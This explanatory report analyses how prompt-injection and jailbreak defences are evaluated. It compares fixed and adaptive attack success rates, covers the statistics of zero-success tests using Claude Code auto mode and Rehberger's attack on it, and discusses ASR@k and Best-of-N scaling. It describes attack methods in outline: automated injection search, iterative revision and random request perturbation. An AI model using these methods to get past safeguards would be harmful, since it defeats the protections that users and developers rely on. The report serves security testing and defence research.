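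The standard injection failed on GPT-5 Mini even with no defence, so a developer who tested a new filter only on that model could report a perfect score for a filter that did nothing. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON stopped the standard injection, which otherwise worked 30% of the time, but the search method beat both in most tasks. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

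Nasr and colleagues summarise the results for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as a rise in attack success rate from as low as 1% to above 95%. The 1% is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist injections, where the search raised the rate to 99%. On GPT-5 Mini, the search reached only 47% against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching. They expect that a larger budget would raise these rates too, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

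The two columns for each model also differ in the number of tries. The standard injection is a single template, while the search method could make up to 800 queries per task. Some of the increase therefore comes from trying more often, as with the 392 responses in the earlier comparison of jailbreak methods. The search rarely needed all 800 queries. With no defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of its successes came within 13 queries, and even against MELON on GPT-5 Mini, half came within 110.

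The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them which defence, if any, they were facing. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search method had attacked, the search succeeded in 69%. The entrants together succeeded in all of them, although the best single entrant managed only 75%. Most submissions failed. On GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only about 0.2% worked, but the defence still counts as broken when success is measured per scenario.

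An automated attacker can also adapt to the judge. In the attack on StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by exploiting a known quirk of language models, but the higher score was not evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

They warn against using their figures to rank the defences, because the tests and attacks differ from one defence to another. They also assumed ample computing power and tested only whether a determined attacker could get through, not how hard each defence was to break. Two defences with the same 95% attack success rate might take very different amounts of time and money to break.

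### The size of the gap

Later tests have found the same pattern in newer models. In *BrowseSafe++*, researchers from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected injections from live websites that a browser agent had visited. They tried these injections on seven models in 1,024 tasks. If an injection failed, a program revised it in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all.

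| Model | Original injection | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |

The fixed rates are poor predictors even of which model is safer. GPT-5.5 had the lowest fixed rate, but revised injections succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Sonnet 5. Kimi K2 had the same fixed rate as Haiku 4.5 but was the most vulnerable of the seven models to revised injections. The success rate of revised injections also depended on the attacker's goal. They changed Sonnet 5's answer in 41% of the tasks where that was the aim, but got it to change something in an application, such as a file or a message, in only 8% of the tasks with that aim.

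In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences on two small open models, comparing the most successful of several fixed attacks on each defence with the most successful of six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for the best fixed attacks and 41.8% for the best adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks had the largest increases. On Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the best attack rose from 5.7% to 50% against PIGuard, from 6.0% to 30% against MELON, and from 4.5% to 25% against MetaSecAlign when the attacks were adaptive.

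These comparisons use different sets of cases for fixed and adaptive attacks. The fixed rates come from 420 cases. Because adaptive attacks are expensive, the researchers ran them on only 40 of those cases, chosen because a fixed attack had already succeeded there against the undefended model. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 20 of the 40. If it had failed in all of the other 380 cases, its rate over the full set would have been 20/420, or 4.8%, slightly below the best fixed attack. If it had succeeded in all of them, the rate would have been 95%. The true rate is probably well above 4.8%, since it would be odd for the attack to work only on the chosen cases, but how far above is uncertain. The results from Chen and colleagues are stronger evidence because both of their columns cover the same tasks.

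It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from attackers learning from the system's responses. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compared a fixed benchmark with an attacker who had ten attempts at each forbidden behaviour. Success rose by between 8 and 40 percentage points, depending on the model and the defence. On Qwen, one of the two models, most of the rise remained even when the attacker never saw the responses, so the extra attempts seem to have mattered more than learning. A deployed system may face both repeated attempts and learning, but a tester who wants to know why a defence failed needs to separate their effects, for example by giving the fixed attacks the same number of attempts.

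### Defences that held up

Some defences have survived adaptive tests, and several of these do not depend on the model recognising an attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated campaigns of 500 rounds against defences meant to stop a model from disclosing protected information. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The strongest of the defences that failed lasted between 247 and 277 rounds, so a test that stopped after 200 would have missed their failures.

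Another approach limits what an agent may do, even if an attacker has manipulated it. Progent, for instance, checks each action against a written policy before the agent can carry it out. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks on a small open model from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed by hand to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

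The 2.6% probably understates how often the best adaptive attacker would succeed. That attacker can always reuse the old attacks, so it should do at least as well as the fixed set. A lower measured rate means that the adaptive attack tested was weaker than the standard ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, also sometimes gives lower rates than fixed attacks, because its rules require a newly written injection even when an old one would have worked better. Narisetty and colleagues tested only one attack template and a weak model, and they rightly say only that their result is consistent with such defences being harder to beat.

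A mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, as long as its assumptions hold. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system with a proven limit on who can authorise an action. No adaptive attacker broke that limit, including one with full knowledge of the defence. A separate part of the system, which the researchers had tested but not proved secure, became modestly weaker under the same attacks.

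Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because injections against them were bound to fail in most of the study's scenarios. But an agent can't always plan in advance. If a user asks it to do whatever a colleague's latest email requires, it has to read the email first.

Training may help too. In a study by He and colleagues, models were trained to check whether each action followed from the user's request, and none of six adaptive attacks succeeded in more than three of the 40 cases (7.5%). But the researchers were testing their own defence, and the attacks were limited to at most a few hundred queries per case. In the DeepMind results, a stronger attacker sometimes beat a model against which weaker attackers failed completely, which is a reason to treat such figures as provisional.

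### Training on the test attacks

A developer can lower the ASR on a public attack set without making the system much safer. Suppose attackers know 20 ways to disguise a malicious instruction, and a public set of 1,000 attacks uses five of them. The developer trains a filter on the set until it blocks all 1,000. The ASR falls to zero, but attackers can still use the 15 disguises that the filter wasn't trained on.

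This can happen even if nobody trains on the set directly. A developer who tries ten safety prompts and keeps the one with the lowest ASR has used the test attacks to choose the design. The chosen prompt may be better in general, or it may just suit those attacks. To find out, the developer needs to test it on attacks that weren't used to choose it.

He et al. found that even training on automatically generated attacks can be too narrow. They had an attacking model write new injections and trained Qwen3-4B on the successful ones. They rewarded the attacking model only for success, so it kept reusing what already worked, and its injections clustered around two templates. Training lowered the average ASR on unfamiliar fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, but raised it on one unfamiliar family from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive search still succeeded against the trained model in 40% of cases.

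Training on more varied attacks made the adaptive search much less successful. The search succeeded in 50% of cases against a model trained only on fixed attacks. When He and colleagues also rewarded the attacking model for finding new strategies and trained on the results, the success rate fell to 17.5%. Image researchers had reached a similar conclusion years earlier. According to Nasr and colleagues, training on attacks prepared in advance gave little lasting protection, and the training that worked created new attacks throughout.

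Filters can fail on unfamiliar text even when no attacker is adapting to them. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), one small filter caught only 43.5% of injections written in programming vocabulary. A likely cause, according to research cited in *Confidently Wrong* (2026), is that developers often train and test a filter on parts of the same dataset, so it can score well on both parts by learning quirks of that dataset. Filters score lower when tested on a dataset from a different source.

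### Uses for a fixed set

Fixed sets are still useful for regression tests, which check that a change to a system has not brought back an old weakness. A developer reruns the same attacks after each update, so a clear rise in the ASR must come from the system or its settings. Adaptive tests are less suited to this because an attacking program may find a weakness in one run and miss it in the next.

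Fixed attack sets are also cheap and easy to rerun. Other researchers can rarely rerun an adaptive test because, as Kurakin and colleagues point out, most teams withhold their code or attacking models for fear of misuse. The only open adaptive attacker they could find broke 2 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's full safeguards on, while their own broke 6 within 25 queries. Two companies that each publish an adaptive ASR have probably used different attackers, so the company with the lower rate may have used a weaker attacker. Testing both systems on the same fixed set removes that problem, provided neither company has trained on the set and its creators didn't develop the attacks against only one of the systems.

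A high ASR on a fixed set is more informative than a low one because it is enough to show that the system is vulnerable. If a standard injection works on 30% of tasks, as it did on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the developer can fix that problem before running an expensive adaptive test.

Some attackers don't adapt. They copy an existing injection and leave it on a web page for any agent that visits. Past attacks are the right thing to measure for these attackers, and the rates of 0.49% to 4.00% for the original injections in *BrowseSafe++* are a reasonable first estimate of how often such attacks work. But Chen and colleagues found most of their candidate pages with an AI classifier and a list of telltale phrases, so the collection probably contains too few of the injections that are hardest to spot.

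## What zero successes in a test can show

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it normally asked the user to approve each risky command. Anthropic then changed the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans to auto mode, in which a classifier decides which commands can go ahead. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes results from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 did equally well.

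Twelve days after the change, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs as wunderwuzzi, reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that his attacks on the same model in the same mode succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but the agent took a series of steps that each looked reasonable and together led it to run the attacker's code. Rehberger tried three variants five times each, and two worked three times each while the third worked four times (*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, 2026).

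### The rule of three

The true attack success rate can be above zero even if every attempt in a test fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the true rate were 0.1%, 720 attempts would all fail about 49% of the time. If it were 1%, they would all fail less than 0.1% of the time.

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a zero would happen exactly 5% of the time:

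(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When *p* is small, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 720 attempts, it gives 3/720, or about 0.42%, so zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in 240.

The 95% means that, over many tests, limits calculated this way will be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that the rate for auto mode has a 95% chance of being below 0.42%. To calculate that chance, you would also need to say how likely each possible rate was before the test.

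A low upper limit on the success rate can still leave room for many working attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) combined 67 jailbreak techniques into more than 100 million possible variants and tested 1,000 random ones on each model. A variant counted as a working jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the forbidden requests in at least one subject, such as chemical weapons. None of those tested on Claude Fable 5 did. If the 1,000 were independent draws, the upper limit is 0.3%, which would still allow up to 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million variants. Timm and colleagues convert their zeros into a minimum cost of finding a jailbreak and say the true cost could be far higher.

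Rehberger's results need a two-sided interval. For three successes in five runs, the lower end of an exact 95% interval is the success rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would be that rare. This interval runs from about 15% to 95%. For four successes in five, it runs from about 28% to 99.5%. If the three variants are equally effective, we can pool them into ten successes in 15 runs, which narrows the interval to between 38% and 88%.

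Five runs are too few to estimate closely how often the attack works, but they are enough to rule out a rate as low as 0.42%. At that rate, three or more successes would occur in fewer than one in a million sets of five runs. Chance therefore can't explain the difference between the two tests.

### Ten runs of the same scenario

The upper limit of 0.42% depends on the 720 attempts being independent, and they probably weren't. Runs of the same scenario share a task and an attack goal, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same result, the last nine would add no information, so the effective sample would be 72 rather than 720 and the upper limit would be about 4.1%.

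The truth is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians measure how alike the runs are with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if runs of the same scenario always agree. With *m* runs of each scenario, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent attempts that would be about as informative, is:

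effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

For the auto mode test, *n* is 720 and *m* is 10:

| ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.79% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Testers can't estimate ρ from a test in which every attempt failed, because the runs all have the same outcome whether or not they are independent. They need results from a system that some of the attacks beat. Trajectory Labs had such results from running the same scenarios on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a rival coding agent, where 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. Those successes might have come from five scenarios in which nearly every attempt succeeded, or from 42 scenarios in which only one did. Testers would need the number of successes in each scenario to tell which.

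Gray Swan's computer-use test of Opus 5, described earlier, shows how badly the calculation can go wrong. All of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from one of the 14 scenarios. If the testers had left that scenario out, they would have recorded no successes in 2,600 attempts, and the rule of three would have given a limit of about 0.12%. The rate with the scenario included was 0.54%. Counting 13 scenarios instead of 2,600 attempts gives a limit of about 21%, which is above the share of scenarios in which attacks actually succeeded (one in 14, or about 7%).

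Attempts can also affect each other. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting the public to email an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and trick it into revealing a secret file. Over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. If every email counts as independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.05%. But one person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and when the assistant read emails in batches, a few obvious attacks at the start made it more likely to treat the rest as attacks, so Irarrázaval had to give each email a fresh context. Counting people instead of emails raises the limit to 0.15%. For a conclusion about email assistants in general, the sample is one assistant, and the exact upper limit is 95%.

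### Many copies of one attack

Different scenarios can share an attack technique, which shrinks the effective sample further. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on a study in which researchers ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

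The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked them with three methods that were new to both copies. The best of these methods hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. A difference of eight tasks could be due to chance, but the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the team tried.

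The researchers' explanation is that both programs kept reusing tricks that worked, as He and colleagues' attacking model had done. Both include a check meant to force variety, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their program satisfied the check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of successful attacks may therefore be rewordings of a few.

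A similar problem can affect attacks that fail. Suppose the 72 scenarios in the auto mode test used only six techniques, and each technique either works everywhere or nowhere. The sample size would then be six, and the upper limit on the share of techniques that work would be about 39%. This is an extreme case, but Anthropic did not break its results down by technique, so readers can't tell how far the real test was from it. Timm and colleagues allow for this problem by using an effective sample size that discounts near-duplicate jailbreaks.

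Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, recommend reporting how many kinds of technique worked alongside the attack success rate. They cite a comparison in which a search that kept exploiting known weaknesses had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that kept exploring had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. They also cite a finding that the usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of the six classes of injection technique in one classification. They write that a benchmark's success rate "cannot register a weakness, or a fix, in a technique it omits".

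Some large collections are less repetitive. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public contest that produced 208,095 different attack prompts. When the researchers sorted these into 500 groups, the largest contained about 3,000 prompts, or 1.4%. Hundreds of human entrants probably think of more tricks than a single program. But the researchers grouped the prompts by their wording, so they may have split one trick into many groups.

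### An attack from outside the sample

The limit of 0.42% wouldn't have applied to Rehberger's attack even if all 720 attempts had been independent and each had used a different technique. It applies only to new attempts drawn from the same source as the 720, with the same kinds of task and the same way of writing attacks. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Rehberger built his for Opus 5 in auto mode, specifically to see whether the result of zero successes would hold.

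Both results can therefore be right. Attacks from Trajectory Labs' source rarely or never succeed, and at least one attack from elsewhere succeeds often.

The word "unseen" causes some of the confusion. According to Rehberger, Boris Cherny of Anthropic had said that layered defences could reduce prompt injection to approximately zero on unseen attacks. The attacks were unseen because Trajectory Labs had kept its scenarios from Anthropic, which stops a developer from training on the test. But a scenario that is new to the developer can still belong to a familiar kind. Rehberger's attack was new to the developer and also of an unfamiliar kind.

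Anthropic could also reply that its claim was only about prompt injection. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Limiting the claim this way defends the 0% but makes it less useful to a programmer, who loses control of the computer whether or not the attack counts as prompt injection.

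Anthropic's staff had also made broader claims. Shortly before the test came out, Cat Wu, who works on the product, said "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison (2026) quotes her in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published 18 days before Rehberger's post. In the same piece, Willison asked for more independent confirmation and suggested that a malicious software package might get past auto mode.

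Rehberger's figures are similarly limited. His 15 runs all tested versions of one idea, so they don't show how often attacks on auto mode succeed in general. He also presumably developed the attack until it worked, and a success rate measured after that doesn't show how many ideas fail. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes him as calling his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Still, one working attack is enough to show that auto mode doesn't stop every attack.

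### Would more runs have caught it?

The test missed Rehberger's attack because none of its 72 scenarios contained it, not because 720 attempts were too few. If an attack works 60% of the time, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000, so ten runs of a single scenario containing the attack would almost certainly have exposed it.

Running the same scenarios more often would only have made the result look better. With 1,000 runs of each, the testers would have made 72,000 attempts. If all had failed, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 0.004%, but Rehberger's attack would have worked just as well.

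Adding scenarios might have helped, depending on where they came from. If one in every 1,000 scenarios from Trajectory Labs' source contained an attack like Rehberger's, a set of 72 would have about a 7% chance of including at least one. The testers would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. But if the source only produces planted instructions, adding scenarios will never yield an attack that works without them.

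The better version of the reply is that the testers should have had skilled attackers test the finished product, for the reasons given in the previous section. That might well have caught the problem. But if the attackers had failed, the rule of three would not apply, because it assumes attempts are drawn at random, and attackers choose each attempt based on the last. The testers could report only how hard the attackers had tried, much as Timm and colleagues report a minimum cost.

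### How much credit auto mode deserves

Even for the attacks that Trajectory Labs did test, the zero is weak evidence that auto mode works. The testers also ran the latest Claude models with auto mode off and no additional safeguards, and attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, there were two successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, so at least one model had none even without auto mode. At a rate of 0.09%, a model has about an even chance of resisting 720 attempts in a row.

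The attacks did work on GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding in 19.03% of attempts with its safeguards off and 5.83% with its Auto-review mode on. The test is therefore better evidence that the Claude models resist these particular attacks than that auto mode adds much protection against them. Anthropic says the results should be read as a measurement of the underlying model, because the testers used their own browser connection and left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. It also notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the comparison.

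Anthropic published a worse figure for the classifier in the same post. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones the classifier would miss. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, so the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use. But it is consistent with the 0%, because the classifier's misses will rarely matter if the model hardly ever attempts dangerous actions.

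Rehberger also found that in a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. This problem could not have shown up in a test where every attack failed.

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it said that the feature "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves. According to Rehberger's paraphrase, Anthropic told him that auto mode exists for convenience, relies on a "best-effort classifier" and does not guarantee security. That position is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim to have mitigated nearly every attack. Anthropic closed his report as "Informative", meaning it did not treat the attack as a vulnerability to fix.

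In early September, Anthropic released updates that removed some kinds of action from automatic approval, but it did not say they would stop Rehberger's attack. On October 22 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans, and told users that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked".

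## How success grows with the number of attempts

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, the expression behind the upper limits in the previous section. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

When *p* is 1%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 99.3% in 500. A system that stops 99% of attempts may therefore offer little protection against someone who can make 500.

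### From one goal to many

ASR@k is the average of this chance over all the goals in a test. Testers can't get it by averaging *p* first and then applying the formula. Suppose a test has two goals, and an attempt succeeds 20% of the time on one and never on the other. After ten attempts, the attacker has an 89% chance of reaching the first goal and no chance of reaching the second, so ASR@10 is about 45%. Applying the formula to the average *p* of 10% would give 65%.

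Differences in difficulty between goals always lower ASR@k in this way, because a second success on the same goal adds nothing. If attempts are independent, ASR@1 therefore only sets limits on ASR@k. ASR@k is highest when all goals are equally hard. It is lowest when attempts on any given goal either all succeed or all fail, in which case it equals ASR@1 for any *k*. For a system with an ASR@1 of 4.7%, ASR@100 could be anywhere between 4.7% and 99%.

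Gray Swan measured how often attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the rate was 4.7% with one attempt (ASR@1), 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt at every goal had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been about 38% with ten attempts, slightly above the measured rate, and 99% with 100, far above it.

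One explanation is that some goals were much harder than others. Another is that the attempts at each goal were not independent. For example, many of them may have used the same trick, so that once one failed, the rest probably would too. The three averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

A simple model fits all three figures. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding for 63% of the goals and no chance for the other 37%. The rates would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%. This doesn't prove that 37% of the goals were out of reach, since a model with two adjustable numbers will often fit three data points. But the way the attacks were chosen could have put some goals out of reach in this test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 explains that Gray Swan drew the attacks from a pool that expert red teamers had built up against various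 models, keeping those that worked on several. If nothing in the pool worked on Opus 4.5 for a particular goal, more draws wouldn't have helped, though a new attack might have.

### Newer models

Anthropic has since dropped that benchmark because its models had nearly reached the maximum score. It now reports results on a different Gray Swan benchmark, with budgets of 1, 10 and 15 attempts. Anthropic gave the first results for Opus 5 in July 2026, using 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, used 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The last column shows what the success rate at 15 attempts would be if every attempt had the same chance of success.

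| Model | Card | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if all equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Every measured rate is below the equal-chance figure, though rounding makes the comparison rough for the lowest rates. The 15-attempt rates aren't comparable with the 63% for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts, because the attacks, scenarios and budgets all differ.

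Opus 5 appears twice, and its attack success rate at 15 attempts more than doubled in two months. By September, Gray Swan was also testing it with the classifiers that hand some requests to Opus 4.8. The increase more likely came from the new scenarios and attacks than from the classifiers, because attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded about as often on this benchmark whether Fable 5.1 or Opus 4.8 answered.

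The lowest figures are also based on very few successes. Fable 5.1's results come from 7,124 runs, of which five succeeded. Even if the runs were independent, an exact 95% interval for the rate per attempt would be about 0.02% to 0.16%, and the 1.0% at 15 attempts is presumably just as uncertain.

Much of the trial and error behind these tests also happens before the count of attempts begins, because Gray Swan selects its attacks from successes in public competitions. The benchmark builds on one such competition, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which 272,000 attempts against 13 models produced 8,648 successes, or about one in 31.

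The difference between equally hard and unequally hard goals grows with more attempts. In the coding and computer-use tests of Opus 5 described at the start of this report, about one attempt in 180 succeeded. If all scenarios had been equally easy to break, 200 attempts at each would have broken about two thirds of them in both settings. The attempts actually broke a third of the coding scenarios and one of the 14 computer-use scenarios.

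### Resampling, drawing from a pool and searching

Reports use "*k* attempts" for procedures that differ in what an extra attempt adds.

In resampling, the attacker repeatedly sends the same request, or random variations of it, without learning from the replies. Each goal then has a fixed *p*, so the formula applies to it exactly. The 392 responses per goal in the comparison of jailbreak methods described earlier mostly came from resampling.

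When testers draw from a fixed pool of attacks, the results depend on the pool's size. The September benchmark averages 49 attacks per scenario. Suppose a scenario has 50, and two of them always work on the target while the rest never do. An attacker who tries 15 different attacks has a 51% chance of including at least one that works, and one who tries 49 is certain to. If none of the 50 works, the chance of success stays at zero. The success curve levels off because the pool runs out, so it is weak evidence of how well an attacker who can write a 51st attack would do.

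When an attacker uses feedback from earlier attempts to choose the next one, *p* can rise, so the success rate can exceed the limit for independent attempts. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the original injections hijacked GPT-5.5 in 0.49% of tasks. Independent attempts with that average success rate could have succeeded in at most 27% of tasks after 64 tries. The program that revised the injections after each failure reached 65%.

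The same label can also refer to different procedures from one year to the next. Anthropic described Gray Swan's attacker as having 200 attempts to refine its attack on Opus 4.5. In the coding test on the September 2026 card, Gray Swan trained the attacker on earlier Claude models and, according to Anthropic, ran it unchanged on the new ones. Those 200 attempts are probably between draws from a pool and a guided search.

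### Calculating ASR@k from stored attempts

Testers who have made, say, 100 attempts at each goal can use the results to calculate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts. Putting each goal's observed success rate into the formula gives the wrong answer when successes are few. For example, if one of ten attempts succeeded, the formula with *p* = 10% gives a 65% chance of success within ten attempts, even though those ten attempts did include a success.

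Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, use an exact calculation instead. If *M* is the number of stored attempts at a goal and *s* is the number that succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *N* of them includes at least one success is:

1 − C(*M* − *s*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*)

Here C(*M*, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* attempts from *M*, and C(*M* − *s*, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* attempts that all failed. Averaging over the goals gives ASR@N.

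In the invented test at the start of this report, five of the ten attempts at goal B succeeded and every attempt at the other four goals failed. The ten attempts at goal B form 45 possible pairs, and ten of those pairs contain only failures, so the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 1 − 10/45, or 78%. Averaging over all five goals gives an ASR@2 of 15.6%. The same calculation gives 10% for one attempt. For six or more it gives 20%, because goal B had only five failures and any six attempts must include a success.

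The calculation describes an attacker's chances only if the stored attempts differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their attacks sent the same input every time, to a target model they had set to choose its words with no randomness. The attack's 100 responses per goal were in effect one attempt recorded 100 times. Every response was genuine, so reading the transcripts wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

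They turned the randomness on, reran the whole experiment and now recommend a simple check, which is to divide the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of attempts. In their corrected main tests, this ratio was typically between 0.97 and 1.00. The ratio can be low even when nothing is wrong, because a filter may answer every blocked request with the same standard refusal. Nor does a high ratio prove that the attempts are independent, since a model can refuse in 100 different wordings for the same reason, just as thousands of injections can be rewordings of a few tricks.

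### Forecasting larger budgets

The exact calculation can't go beyond the number of stored attempts. To find the success rate after 10,000 attempts, an evaluator must either make that many or extend the curve from fewer.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced an attack that repeatedly sends a forbidden request with small random changes to its spelling and capital letters, until the model gives a harmful answer or the attack reaches a limit on attempts. The attack needs no knowledge of the model and doesn't learn from its replies. They tested it on 159 forbidden requests, and people checked the responses that an AI judge had flagged.

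Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the plain requests when asked once. With the random changes, the attack reached 41% of the goals within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it reached 89% within 10,000. Over 500 attempts, changing the requests reached 3.5 to 22 times as many goals as repeating them unchanged, depending on the model.

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate roughly followed a curve with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

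−log(ASR@N) = *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

Under this power law, each tenfold increase in *N* multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a *b* of about 0.28, which makes that factor roughly one half. If the curve continued, another 90,000 attempts at each goal would raise the success rate from 78% to only about 88%.

Hughes and colleagues tested the curve as a forecast by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate at the end of the full run, which was 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and sound. The average error was 4.6 percentage points, and the forecasts were consistently too low for models on which the attack eventually did very well. For some other models, the measured curve flattened near the end, but this was partly an artefact of stopping the attack at the first response the judge flagged. If a person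 later rejected that response, the goal counted as a failure even though more attempts might have reached it.

### Why a power law might appear

For a single goal, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, much faster than a power law. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging over goals of different difficulty can produce a power law.

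They assume that each goal has its own success rate per attempt, θ, and that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1). The smaller α is, the more goals have a success rate close to zero.

A goal with success rate θ survives *N* attempts with probability (1 − θ)^*N*. Multiplying this by the density simply replaces β with β + *N*, so the average over all goals has an exact answer:

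failure rate after *N* attempts = Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *N*) / (Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *N*))

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When *N* is large, this is close to a constant times *N*^(−α).

After *N* attempts, most of the goals the attacker has not achieved have a per-attempt success rate below about 1/*N*. The share of goals with a success rate below any small value *x* is proportional to *x*^α, so the share not achieved after *N* attempts is roughly proportional to *N*^(−α).

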